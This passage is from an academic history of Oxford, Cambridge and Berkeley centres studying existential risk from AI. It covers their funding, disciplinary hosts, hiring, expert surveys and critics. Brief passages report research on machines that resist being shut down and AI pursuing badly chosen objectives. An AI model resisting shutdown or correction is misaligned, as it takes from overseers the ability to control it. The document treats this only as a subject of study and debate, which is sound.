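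The Trust had weighed the future of AI against respectable subjects, so Price could cite its decision to a sceptical colleague in a way that he could not cite a gift from Tallinn.

The grant's ten-year length also mattered, since CSER and FHI relied on much shorter grants and contracts. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), in *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge*, expected the money to create about ten postdoctoral posts. He thought such long funding was a big step towards a field where talented people could expect lasting careers.

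The competition rewarded original ideas and good researchers, so the award is not evidence that the Trust's board thought AI was dangerous. A board member could have admired the ideas and the researchers while thinking superintelligence very unlikely.

### Five professors at four universities

Price led the bid with Zoubin Ghahramani, a Cambridge professor of information engineering who specialised in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data. Bostrom at Oxford, Russell at Berkeley and the AI researcher Murray Shanahan at Imperial College London led partner groups, which CFI called "spokes". Ó hÉigeartaigh developed the proposal at CSER, with help from CRASSH, but CFI was a separate centre.

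This arrangement left each person less exposed. If Price had led alone, computer scientists could have dismissed the centre as philosophers speculating about machines they didn't understand. Having Ghahramani as deputy director made that harder. His own colleagues had little reason to see him as an alarmist, since a philosopher ran the centre and it covered many topics. The spokes also reduced the risk, as no university had to answer for the whole enterprise and every spoke leader had a post elsewhere if it failed. Ghahramani probably did most to reassure machine-learning researchers, because the other four were already known for taking the long-term danger seriously.

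The statements that the University of Cambridge (2015) released with the news show how much freedom the broader wording gave the researchers. Russell repeated his line about the biggest event in human history. Ghahramani talked about machines that recognise images, translate languages and drive cars, and about making sure that research "continues to benefit humanity", which he could say without having any opinion about superintelligence.

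Other machine-learning researchers were also willing to be associated with CFI. The Cambridge Machine Learning Group's *Zoubin Ghahramani and Adrian Weller involved with the Centre for the Future* (2016) announced that Weller would lead the centre's project on trust and transparency. How to make a program's decisions fair and understandable was a respectable technical problem, regardless of one's views about the distant future.

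### The argument for joining present and future

The University's launch notice for CFI listed autonomous weapons, responsible innovation, transparent algorithms and the effects of AI on democracy among the centre's first topics. None of these depends on machines that outdo humans. Stephen Hawking went further in his launch speech, printed in The Long and Short's *'Every aspect of our lives will be transformed'* (2016). He began with weapons, oppression and economic disruption, then warned that AI might one day develop "a will of its own" that conflicts with ours.

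Hawking listed present and future dangers together but did not explain why one centre should study both. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019) tried to give a reason in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*. Stephen Cave, a philosopher and former diplomat, was CFI's executive director, so he and Ó hÉigeartaigh were defending the design of their own centre. They described two communities of researchers who seemed to have little to do with each other. One worked on immediate or imminent problems such as privacy and biased algorithms, and the other on less certain dangers such as AI with broad superhuman abilities.

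Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that each group had a reason to pay attention to the other:

- People worried about the long term should care about present problems, because today's policies, research directions and collaborations could affect how things turn out later.
- People worried about present problems could use the other group's work on forecasting and on planning for different outcomes.

Autonomous weapons are a convenient example. If governments agree on a way to inspect today's weapons, they might later use it for much more capable systems. A diplomat drafting the agreement also needs some idea of what such weapons will be able to do in 20 years, or the text will soon be out of date.

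The argument gives both groups good reason to look for connections, but they may not find any. Rules about how companies store medical records, for example, may do nothing to make a superhuman machine safer. Forecasts are useful only if they are fairly accurate, and Rees had pointed out that experts' forecasts tend to be poor. So a centre that relies on this argument still has to show, for each project, that its work on present problems is relevant to later ones.

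Some projects at Cambridge did have a clear link. Jess Whittlestone led one for CFI and CSER on "intermediate" advances, meaning AI that falls short of human level but could still have extreme and lasting effects on society. According to Cambridge's Trust & Technology Initiative, the project also examined what people could do now to influence those effects. This question is relevant to both communities, and researchers can work on it without believing in superintelligence.

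*Bridging the gap*, a later paper on AI policy, borrows a different solution from law, the "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same policy without settling their different reasons for it. Someone worried about unfair loan decisions and someone worried about human extinction might both want companies to test their systems before release. CFI's name worked in much the same way, since Bostrom and a specialist in algorithmic fairness could both support research on the future of intelligence.

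### Distraction, disguise and dilution

The broad approach left CFI open to criticism from both communities. Two weeks before the launch, the risk researcher Seth Baum (2016) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that many people in AI disliked all the attention to superintelligence. He quoted Kate Crawford, a principal researcher at Microsoft, who had called it "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". Sætra and a co-author name Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender among the critics of similar attention in 2023. Crawford, Gebru and Bender were not writing about CFI, but their complaint applies to any centre that presents long-term danger as a leading reason to study AI.

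Crawford's complaint fits CFI's publicity better than its funding. Hawking's remark that AI would be either the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity dominated reports of the launch, but much of the Leverhulme grant paid for work on the kind of present problems she wanted people to study.

In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2018) replied that the quarrel over dates was a poor use of attention. He proposed instead to distinguish people who develop AI for its intellectual interest from people who want it to benefit society, which would make Crawford and Bostrom allies.

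A more suspicious critic might say that CFI's name disguised its founders' real concerns. Ó hÉigeartaigh did describe the centre a little differently to different readers. Effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their time and money, had supported CSER. When he wrote to them, he put long-term safety at CFI's core and called its remit "slightly broader" than CSER's focus on catastrophic AI risk (*New Leverhulme Centre on the Future of AI*). In the version for the Future of Life Institute, the remit was "broader", without the "slightly". The University's press release stressed opportunities as well as challenges.

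But the founders were open about their long-term concern, and the Trust knew it was funding work on it. The same press release opened with machines that might become much more intelligent than humans, and the Trust itself described CFI's subject as "the long-term impacts of artificial intelligence".

People who worry mainly about catastrophe could make the opposite complaint, that broad wording wins a centre respect by drawing it away from the danger that justified it. Leverhulme CFI's *Completed Projects* provides some evidence for this. It lists ten projects, two of them with almost the same description, and only one is squarely about long-term risk. That project, on value alignment, included research at FHI on machines that do not resist being shut down, according to Leverhulme CFI's *Value alignment problem*. Two more, on forecasting AI breakthroughs and on responsible innovation, are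 partly about long-term risk. The list is a rough guide, since it omits other projects, such as Weller's, and gives no budgets.

Leverhulme CFI later organised its work into five programmes, only one of which has the long-term safety of AI as its stated aim. In an online discussion of how many people worked on AI risk, Ó hÉigeartaigh objected to a count that included all 25 of CFI's full-time staff. He estimated that "maybe a quarter" did work relevant to governing AI powerful enough to transform society.

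These figures don't fit easily with his 2015 statement that long-term safety would be at the centre's core. Still, a quarter of 25 is about six people, and in August 2016 CSER had only eight researchers covering every kind of catastrophe.

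## Philosophy, computer science or an interdisciplinary institute as host

The Leverhulme Trust rewarded CFI for mixing disciplines, but universities mostly hire, promote and teach through single departments. A centre's host therefore strongly influenced whom the centre could employ and what its staff had to publish. FHI belonged to a philosophy faculty and CHAI to computer science, while CSER and CFI developed around an interdisciplinary institute. The entries below describe tendencies, and each has exceptions.

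| | Philosophy (FHI) | Computer science (CHAI) | Interdisciplinary institute (CSER, CFI) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who approves appointments | Panels that include academics from outside the centre | The department, for professors and doctoral students | Panels that no single discipline controls |
| What counts as good work | Articles in well-regarded journals | Papers at selective AI conferences | Whatever each researcher's own field values |
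| Who can be hired | Junior researchers from several fields, but few senior ones from outside philosophy | Mostly computer scientists, with others as staff or affiliates | Postdocs from almost any field |
| Which students come | From 2018, doctoral students from across Oxford | Berkeley doctoral students, mostly in computer science | Few at first, since most posts were for postdocs |
| What questions they can ask | Almost any | Mainly ones they can state and test technically | Almost any that a funder will pay for |
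| What happens when the centre grows | Philosophers have to manage many people outside their field | Professors take on more students and affiliates | The number of short contracts rises |

### Philosophy at Oxford

Philosophers are used to questions with no agreed method, such as what people owe to future generations, so their faculty was a reasonable place to study humanity's long-term prospects. FHI also had an ally there in the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics. Sandberg recalls that FHI "incubated inside and alongside" the centre for a long time, and the two remained close until FHI moved offices in 2021. Both groups thought practical ethics could cover global policy and people not yet born, as well as the hospital bedside decisions many people associate with it. This connected FHI's stranger topics to an accepted branch of philosophy.

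FHI's researchers used their freedom to study a wide range of subjects. They estimated the natural rate of human extinction from fossil evidence and studied how an advanced civilisation might spread through space. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Sandberg asked how far anyone should trust a very small probability, such as the chance that a particle accelerator will destroy the Earth. They pointed out that the chance that the experts have made a mistake can be much larger than the probability the experts calculated.

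Some invented numbers show why this matters. Suppose physicists calculate a 1 in a billion chance of disaster, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that their reasoning is badly wrong, in which case the true chance is 1 in 10,000. The possibility of error then adds 1/1,000 × 1/10,000, or 1 in 10 million, which is 100 times the physicists' figure. The three published the argument in the *Journal of Risk Research* in 2010. It drew on both philosophy and physics, and a researcher in an ordinary department might have struggled to find time for it.

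Academics outside FHI still had a say in who did this work. When Sandberg applied in 2005, he had a doctorate in computational neuroscience. Ough reports that he got the job after explaining some of his doctoral work to the Faculty's assessors and showing them that he was also good at web design. The philosophy faculty's panel was evidently willing to accept a scientist for a junior, fixed-term post.

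Senior appointments were much harder. Sandberg writes that hiring senior people whose discipline belonged to another faculty was "nearly impossible to arrange". He also complains that the system favoured people with conventional careers, typically postdocs from elite universities, and that this sometimes stopped FHI from hiring people from under-represented groups.

Bostrom blamed the way philosophers think about academic posts. He told Ough that the Faculty hires someone to teach ancient philosophy and, when that person retires 40 years later, hires someone else to teach ancient philosophy. FHI wanted to be able to change direction much faster. This is a caricature of the Faculty, but a teaching faculty has good reasons for caution. Philosophers can't easily judge a biologist's research, and they may have nothing for a senior biologist to teach if the grant runs out. FHI did manage some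 exceptions, such as Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who came in 2017 to set up its AI governance programme.

FHI and the Faculty also disagreed about what counted as good work. Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told Ough that the Faculty's "currency" was "peer-reviewed papers in prestigious journals that get cited a lot", while FHI's was "cool ideas that could improve the world". As donors gave more money with fewer conditions, FHI's staff felt less pressure to write conventional papers, so their colleagues in philosophy had less to judge them by.

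In 2019, FHI staff used a Google document to list things that might destroy the institute. Ten of them endorsed the worry that too much research stayed in private Google documents and had little wider effect.

Growth made the arrangement more awkward. FHI had about 40 staff at its peak, just before the pandemic. According to Ough, it was by then larger than the faculty that housed it and employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers, so the Faculty's administrators were handling contracts for specialists in AI and biological weapons. Dafoe's programme became FHI's largest team, and Sandberg says it left the University in 2021 to escape the Faculty's bureaucratic restrictions. FHI's closing statement described a "precarious existence at the margins of a single philosophy department", a fair description even of its most successful years.

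### Computer science at Berkeley

CHAI had less need to justify itself, because most of its senior members already worked in the field that would judge its research. *CHAI Progress Report* (Russell, 2022) reports that in April 2022 the centre had nine faculty investigators, 18 affiliated academics and about 30 graduate students and postdocs, but only five staff. CHAI could grow without many new posts at Berkeley because other departments and universities already employed its affiliates. In the 18 months to the end of 2021, it added eight affiliates and eight graduate students but only one postdoc.

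The department also gave CHAI access to students who had come to Berkeley to work on other topics. Rohin Shah began a doctorate on program synthesis, in which a computer writes programs. He then became convinced that building safe AI was important and moved to CHAI at the start of his fourth year, according to Machine Ethics' *AI alignment with Rohin Shah*. He didn't have to change university or start a new degree. CHAI's *Spotlights* describes how Dylan Hadfield-Menell's research also turned towards safety while he was at Berkeley. CHAI held weekly research meetings for such students, so they could get advice and criticism from people working on similar problems.

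These cases suggest the department was willing to let students work on AI safety, though they don't show what professors outside CHAI thought of it. Later appointments are better evidence that computer scientists respected the students. By 2023, people who had trained at CHAI as students or postdocs had become professors at MIT, Princeton, Oregon State and Carnegie Mellon. Those departments presumably hired them for their technical results and may not have cared about existential risk.

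Russell did not want his approach to remain within what he called "a relatively small and cloistered AI safety community", and the department's standards for good research suited him. CHAI's researchers published 54 papers in those 18 months. In a later paper they described a simple way to beat Go programs that play better than any human. Russell called it "a silly strategy that no human would fall for". Even computer scientists who thought superintelligence was nonsense could verify from the games that the programs had lost.

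The disadvantage was that researchers were drawn towards problems they could state precisely and test. For example, Open Philanthropy expected that CHAI might study how to trade off different people's interests, which philosophers have long debated. CHAI's researchers addressed this by extending a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Harsanyi assumed, roughly, that a group and all its members choose rationally under uncertainty, and that the group prefers whatever all its members prefer. He proved that the group must then act as if it were maximising a weighted sum of what its members want. CHAI's version also covers people who disagree about how likely things are.

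However, Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine the weights. A machine's designers would still have to decide whether to count everyone equally and whether to count people who do not yet exist. These are moral questions, which computer science conferences are poorly suited to settle.

The pull towards technical work did not exclude wider interests. Russell and professors of economics and philosophy taught a graduate course on making decisions for many people, and CHAI also produced a broad survey of the ways AI could threaten human existence. CHAI's doctoral students included one in neuroscience and one in "machine ethics and epistemology".

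CHAI could also hire scientific staff who were not professors. Its first research scientist, Andrew Critch, came from Yudkowsky's institute, according to Timelines. Jonathan Stray, a senior scientist, helped write a brief on social media to the US Supreme Court, which argued that a company's liability should depend on whether it had contributed to harm, not on the type of algorithm it used. CHAI could therefore do policy work, but Russell did much of it himself, and few academics receive as many invitations from governments as he does.

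### Interdisciplinary institutes at Oxford and Cambridge

FHI had some of the benefits of an interdisciplinary host through the Oxford Martin School. Sandberg writes that the School overcame many of the barriers between Oxford's faculties and colleges. Its director, Ian Goldin, expected researchers to answer the question "so what?" by explaining how their work could change the world. If they could, the School helped them reach policymakers.

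In 2011 the School and FHI began a programme on the impacts of future technology. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne worked there on their widely quoted estimate that 47 per cent of jobs might be at risk from automation. The programme also brought in the philosopher Vincent Müller, who was responsible for much of the success of FHI's AI conferences.

But the Oxford Martin School's funding for FHI ended in 2015, according to its *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* (2018). Many FHI researchers kept collaborating with people at the School, but the School couldn't overrule the Philosophy Faculty if an FHI researcher needed a job. After FHI closed, Ord found a place at the School, where he was working on AI governance in late 2024.

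At Cambridge, by contrast, CRASSH housed CSER directly. CSER could hire postdocs from several disciplines without having to persuade any one department that existential risk was part of its field. CFI could also put philosophers and machine-learning researchers on the same project. Starting in an interdisciplinary institute was probably the easiest way for a new subject to get into a university.

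CSER was in a weaker position to ask for permanent posts. When one of its postdocs left, no established degree course was short of a lecturer, so no department had a reason to argue for a replacement. Most of the senior academics who helped CSER had chairs elsewhere. They could supervise a postdoc and speak up for the centre, but their own departments also had vacancies to fill.

Younger researchers at a mixed institute also still have to write papers that conventional academics will recognise, but the pressure comes from their next employer rather than their present one. An ecologist at CSER who wants a permanent job will usually have to impress an ecology department, where a report on ten threats to civilisation may count for less than an article in a good ecology journal. Price's expectation that postdocs would publish in their own disciplines therefore made sense for their careers, even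 though it pulled them away from the subject that had brought them together.

### An imagined candidate

The choice of host could matter a lot to an applicant, as an invented example shows. In 2017, Ruth has just finished a political science doctorate on how governments could check that other countries are not building dangerous AI. She applies to centres with each kind of host.

FHI is keen to hire the political scientist because its AI governance programme is new and needs people with her training. The academics on the panel don't know her field well, so they look for a good university and some published articles, and she has both. She gets a contract for two or three years, with no teaching and a lot of freedom. But FHI renews only about a third of first contracts, and the Faculty has no obvious reason to give a political scientist a permanent post, however good she is. By 2021 she may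 well have left Oxford with the rest of the governance team.

The people at CHAI also think her subject is important, but she doesn't prove theorems or train AI models. A computer science department is unlikely to make her a professor, and the conferences its members respect would probably reject chapters of her thesis. She might get a staff post like Stray's, or Berkeley's political scientists might hire her, and she could then become a CHAI affiliate. In either job she would probably move towards questions she could work on with engineers, such as what an inspector could learn from a computer chip.

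Ruth would find it easiest to join CSER or CFI. Both want people who can talk to governments, and she wouldn't need to pass as a philosopher or a programmer. But her job would last only as long as the grant, with no department of existential risk to promote her. If she wanted to stay in academia, she would have to spend part of her time turning her policy reports into articles for political science journals.

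All these hosts could give Ruth a good start, but her best chance of a permanent academic job would be in a political science department, and none of the four centres belonged to one.

### The proposed move to Physics

As FHI's relations with the Philosophy Faculty worsened, its senior staff looked for another home. They considered joining an Oxford college or leaving the University, and they talked to the Faculty of Physics about a transfer. The transfer did not happen, and Ough reports that FHI's staff suspected the Philosophy Faculty of sabotaging it. He offers no other evidence of sabotage, and the University did not answer his detailed questions. The staff may have been right, or the physicists may simply have decided against the transfer.

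Physics was a more plausible choice than it sounds. Bostrom had studied physics, and Sandberg was working out the physical limits on what an advanced civilisation could achieve. Physics departments are also used to large research teams on temporary contracts, so their administrators might have coped better with FHI's size.

But physicists have their own standards for judging research, and much of FHI's work would have counted for little by them. A panel of physicists would have found a paper on the ethics of digital minds at least as hard to judge as philosophers did. The move might have made grants and contracts easier to process without making it easier to agree on whom to hire.

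### The Global Priorities Institute

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI), in the same faculty, took a more conventional approach. Founded in 2018 under the philosopher Hilary Greaves, it studied how people can do the most good. It shared FHI's last office building and its major donor, Open Philanthropy. After an earlier grant in February 2023, Open Philanthropy recommended two more, totalling £2,395,000, for GPI's running costs. Ough called GPI "less zany than FHI" and more academically legible.

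The publications listed on the Global Priorities Institute's website support him. The institute's staff published in *Ethics*, *Noûs* and *The Journal of Philosophy*, among the discipline's most respected journals. It also trained young economists who went on to universities such as Chicago, Stanford and MIT.

GPI's researchers could achieve this while working on AI. In 2024 *Philosophical Studies* published an article by GPI's Elliott Thornley on the shutdown problem, which is roughly how to build a useful machine that will not resist being turned off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had studied much the same problem at Berkeley as a game between a human and a robot. Thornley presented it as a puzzle for decision theorists, who study rational choice. Philosophers and computer scientists could both take the problem seriously once someone put it in terms their reviewers understood.

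GPI also published work by sceptics. The same journal carried an article by the GPI researcher David Thorstad arguing against the singularity hypothesis, a version of I. J. Good's idea about self-improving machines. Papers like this probably made it harder for colleagues to dismiss GPI as a campaign.

GPI also brought in a senior academic from another discipline. In *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*, the economist Eva Vivalt wrote that she was taking leave from the University of Toronto to succeed Greaves as director and planned to return there in the autumn to teach. Because she kept her job in Toronto, Oxford's philosophers presumably did not have to create a permanent post for an economist. GPI relied on outsiders for its most prestigious economics too. Research affiliates, not its own staff, wrote the papers on its list from *Econometrica* and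 the *American Economic Review*.

GPI could still recruit while the Faculty had frozen FHI's hiring, so the Faculty was not opposed to every institute interested in existential risk. GPI's conventional publications may have helped it, but it was also smaller and may have got on better with its host. Sandberg concedes that FHI "did not invest enough in university politics".

When Ough compared the two institutes, he could point out that GPI had survived the Faculty's bureaucracy. GPI closed at the end of July 2025, after seven years. Its website gives no reason, so nobody can fairly blame the Faculty or conclude that legible research was a mistake. But GPI is no longer an example of how to make such an institute last, and FHI survived for 19 years despite its quarrels.

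Within four months of closing FHI, Oxford announced that its Philosophy Faculty would house a new Human-Centered AI Lab for "big-picture thinking" about AI and human flourishing. Ough remarks that the lab sounded much like FHI, but with entirely new staff and far more deference to classical philosophy.

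## How academic colleagues judged the centres' subject

Academics outside the host departments had no say in most of a centre's appointments, but they reviewed its papers and shaped its reputation. The fullest evidence of their views concerns AI researchers, because other academics have polled them about the danger for half a century. Donald Michie, a British pioneer of machine intelligence, surveyed 67 British and American computer scientists in or near the field in 1972, 33 years before FHI opened. He asked about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who answered called it negligible, and most of the rest called it substantial.

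### FHI's own poll

In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom recounted Michie's poll and reported one they ran from FHI in 2012 and 2013. They avoided terms such as "singularity", which might have put some researchers off, and asked about machines that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Respondents had to assume that such machines would exist one day and estimate the chances of good and bad long-run effects on humanity.

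| Group | Replies | Response rate | Average chance of existential catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 49% | 18% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 | 65% | 24% |
| Greek association of AI researchers | 26 | 10% | 6% |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29 | 29% | 8% |

Everyone in the first two groups had attended a conference that Müller or FHI organised or hosted. The Greek researchers and the most cited authors better represent colleagues with no link to FHI. They were much less worried, but only 55 of them replied. People who think the whole idea is confused are also less likely to answer a survey about it. Müller and Bostrom followed up with 28 people who had not replied, and only three then did.

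### Oren Etzioni and the AAAI fellows

Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, objected to the news coverage that *Superintelligence* had inspired. In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main professional association, sent out a survey for him. It went to 193 of the association's fellows, an honour for sustained contributions to the field. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the details. The single question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked when "we will achieve" it. Eighty fellows replied, or 41 per cent:

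| Answer | Share |
| --- | --- |
| In the next 10 years | 0% |
| In the next 10 to 25 years | 7.5% |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% |
| Never | 25% |

Etzioni published the results in *MIT Technology Review* that September, under a headline saying that the experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. He reasoned that anything more than 25 years away was beyond the foreseeable horizon.

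Dafoe and Russell replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that Etzioni had asked experts when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years" in the survey, so Etzioni had counted one of the people best known for worrying about AI as evidence that experts were not worried. Bostrom also expected superintelligence later than most of the people he had polled. Dafoe and Russell added that Etzioni could equally have reported that 75 per cent of experts thought superintelligence inevitable, and that nobody ignores climate change because its worst effects are decades away.

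Russell had just opened CHAI and Dafoe was a research associate of FHI, so neither was neutral. They were right about the question, but their own figures were weaker. They pointed out that more than half of the most cited authors in Bostrom's poll had put the chance of a bad outcome at 15 per cent or higher, but that was about 15 people, and "bad" included outcomes far short of extinction.

Etzioni stood by his data but apologised for quoting an anonymous AAAI fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. This was only one rude remark, but it suggests the kind of comment a young AI researcher might have expected in 2016 after taking a job at FHI.

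### Russell's argument put to the field

A better test took place between Etzioni's survey and his article. In May and June 2016, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences the year before, and they reported the results in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). The invitation offered payment and did not mention the topic, and 352 people (21 per cent) replied. Some of them read and judged an excerpt from Russell's argument that advanced AI might pursue badly chosen objectives.

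| Is this an important problem? | Share | How valuable is work on it now, compared with other problems in the field? | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No, not a real problem | 11% | Much less valuable | 22% |
| No, not an important one | 19% | Less valuable | 41% |
| Yes, moderately important | 31% | As valuable | 28% |
| Yes, important | 34% | More valuable | 7% |
| Yes, among the most important in the field | 5% | Much more valuable | 1.4% |

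Seventy per cent thought Russell had found a problem of at least moderate importance, but 63 per cent thought it less valuable to work on at that time than other problems. Most of the field accepted the subject as legitimate but did not consider it a priority. This is probably the most informative result in any of the surveys, because it separates two opinions that Etzioni's question had combined.

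Researchers were more sceptical of I. J. Good's idea of self-improving machines. Half thought the argument for an "intelligence explosion" was probably wrong, and 29 per cent thought it was probably right. But 48 per cent wanted society to give more priority to research on minimising AI's risks, and only 12 per cent wanted less. Researchers could support this and still have a low opinion of working on Russell's problem, because research on AI's risks also includes more ordinary work, such as making self-driving cars reliable.

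Three of the five researchers behind the survey worked at FHI, which helped pay for it along with the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy. The neutral invitation limits how much this could have skewed the results. More awkwardly, people who ignored the invitation had more citations on average than those who replied, about 4,500 against 2,700, and had been in the field longer. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), based on a survey sent to 2,652 authors in 2019, also found that respondents had weaker citation records than non-respondents. The surveys may therefore reflect the views of the senior professors who run departments less well than those of their younger colleagues. In 2016, though, seniority made little difference to when people expected human-level AI, so the gap may not matter much.

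### From 2016 to 2026

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that Grace's team repeated most of the questions in October 2023, this time with more than 2,700 authors from six leading venues. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the answers to the most direct question, on the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control over the future. The median was 5 per cent, and the mean was higher, at 16.2 per cent, because a minority gave very large figures. In 2016 the median chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, with extinction as the example, had also been 5 per cent. The two questions differ a little, but the answers give no sign that the typical researcher had become more frightened.

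The exact figures are not very reliable, because they depend on how the question is worded. In 2016 researchers gave AI an even chance of outperforming people at every task within 45 years, but when Grace and colleagues asked other researchers about automating every occupation, which is nearly the same thing, they gave it an even chance within 122 years. The choice of sample matters even more. At a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience's average estimate of the danger was 50.5 per cent before anyone had spoken.

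Critics also objected to the 2023 survey's premise. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the machine-learning researcher Tim van Erven complained that the scenarios did not make clear what the imagined AI could do or when it would arrive. He thought this vagueness drew attention away from more urgent harms. According to the article, Grace's organisation, AI Impacts, had also received money from effective altruists. Grace replied that at least one survey should ask whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern. That is a fair reason to ask the question, but it does not make the scenarios any clearer.

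A team at University College London avoided the problem by not suggesting any scenario. In the summer of 2024 it surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) say they believe it is the largest survey of its kind. One question was "What worries you most about AI?" Only 3 per cent named existential risk, and the share was the same in universities and companies, according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*. A larger group mentioned the control or alignment of future systems, which is close to what CHAI studies.

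The 3 per cent and the 38 per cent that *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) takes from the 2023 survey can both be true. The larger figure is the share of researchers who saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at everything. Someone may put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent and still worry more about disinformation, which is already here.

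*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) judged that by November 2026 the question of human extinction from AI had moved from the margins to mainstream scientific and policy debate. The paper, which asked 241 language models about that risk, came from a centre at the University of Jena that studies right-wing extremism and democracy education. In 2012 few academics with no stake in the subject would have spent their time on such a study.

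### Whether AI safety was a science

Surveys of what researchers believe about a danger don't show whether they respect the work on it. FHI's staff published at AI conferences partly to answer doubts about whether their work deserved respect, and Sandberg credits this with helping to establish technical AI safety as a credible field.

Some people who spent time at FHI produced work that AI companies wanted. Ough names Jan Leike and Paul Christiano, who after a period there helped create reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training then steers the model towards the kind they prefer. Major developers adopted the method because it made their products more useful, and doing so didn't require any belief about extinction. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (Andrus, Dean and colleagues, 2021) reported that workshops on AI safety had become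 a regular part of the main AI conferences by 2021, but still called the field a "nascent research community" with no conference of its own.

The label "AI safety" came to cover more than the centres' own concerns. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) sorted 383 papers on making AI safe by the kind of risk they addressed. They found the papers by searching two academic databases and following up references from influential papers. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as mislabelled data that makes a program classify images badly. The smallest of the eight groups, on undesirable behaviour, included work on machines that accept correction or rewrite their own code, which is much closer to what FHI and CHAI worried about. The search favoured the largest group because its terms included "robust", and the review mostly left out unpublished papers and online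 forums, where researchers discuss much of long-term safety. Even so, a university could have a thriving AI safety group in which nobody thought about superintelligence.

Doubts about scientific standards persist. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) checked ten papers on alignment, the problem of making AI systems' goals and behaviour acceptable to people. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its main claim, though nine discussed their limitations seriously. Navaie coded the papers alone, and ten is a tiny sample, but if independent checks were common, at least one paper should have cited one. The pilot study did not examine ordinary AI papers in the same way, so alignment research may be no worse than other AI research.

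### What philosophers thought

An academic from another Oxford department told Ough that the Faculty's philosophers "didn't have much regard for" FHI. This person is unnamed and was describing an impression of other people's opinions. Ough suggests a reason unrelated to the quality of FHI's work, which is that effective altruism's uncompromising concern with maximising good irritates many people. A former FHI member wondered whether jealousy played a part, but both explanations are guesses.

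The evidence that philosophers approved is no stronger. Derek Parfit, one of the most influential moral philosophers of his time, is said to have regarded *Superintelligence* as a "work of importance". But the report of his praise is also hearsay, and Parfit had been Bostrom's landlord.

Hubert Dreyfus, a Berkeley philosopher who had criticised AI since before Michie's poll was published, refused to answer the questionnaire that Müller and Bostrom sent him. He wrote that "any discussion of imminent super-intelligence is misguided" and that such discussion showed no understanding of the failure of all work in AI. He also complained that the questions assumed too much, which was reasonable, since one of them told people to suppose that human-level machines would exist. His claim that all work in AI had failed now looks wrong.

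A subtler objection is that superintelligence may come, but progress in AI will solve the problem of controlling it along the way. On this view, slowing down would only postpone both the solution and the benefits. But a more capable machine is better at pursuing whatever objective it has, including a bad one. Dafoe and Russell compared a similar appeal to AI's benefits with telling nuclear engineers not to study meltdowns because reactors will one day produce cheap electricity.

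Published work is a better sign of where philosophy stood by the 2020s than any of these remarks. *Philosophical Studies* published both Thornley's paper on the shutdown problem and Thorstad's attack on the singularity hypothesis. Editors accept articles on both sides of a dispute only once they think it belongs in the discipline. But both men worked at the Global Priorities Institute, so their articles are weak evidence of how many philosophers elsewhere were interested.

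### Critics of the field's values and networks

Some of the most serious criticism came from the centres' own researchers. Carla Zoe Cremer of FHI and Luke Kemp of CSER argued in *Democratising Risk* (2021) that research on existential risk depended too much on a "techno-utopian approach", a set of ideas based on valuing a technologically advanced future with vast numbers of people. They thought it wrong for a small group to define catastrophe on everyone's behalf, because most of humanity doesn't share those values. They wanted the research to continue, but with a wider range of definitions and methods and more democratic ways of deciding which risks to take.

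Andrus and colleagues, who included a researcher at CHAI, made the related complaint that AI safety researchers were interested in society only when considering catastrophes that threatened humanity's survival. They also thought the field's assumptions about perfectly rational agents had well-known problems. They wanted researchers to spend less time on thought experiments about robots that turn everything into paperclips, and more on comparing how AI systems affect particular societies.

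Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, attacked the field's ideology more broadly. In 2024 they traced both the pursuit of human-level AI and the fear of it to related movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, and linked these to eugenics. Torres had already found a racist email that Bostrom sent to the Extropians list in 1996. Bostrom published the email in January 2023 with an apology that called it disgusting. Critics cited both the email and the apology as evidence of the link to eugenics.

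In 2023, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied how the AI safety field recruits and sustains itself through online forums, careers advice, forecasting and prize competitions. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) summarises their work and that of Gebru and Torres as a charge that AI safety's ties to a few movements made its members think alike and shut out everyone else. The centres' history gives this charge some support. Open Philanthropy was the largest funder of both FHI and CHAI, and helped pay for FHI staff to survey AI researchers about an argument by CHAI's director.

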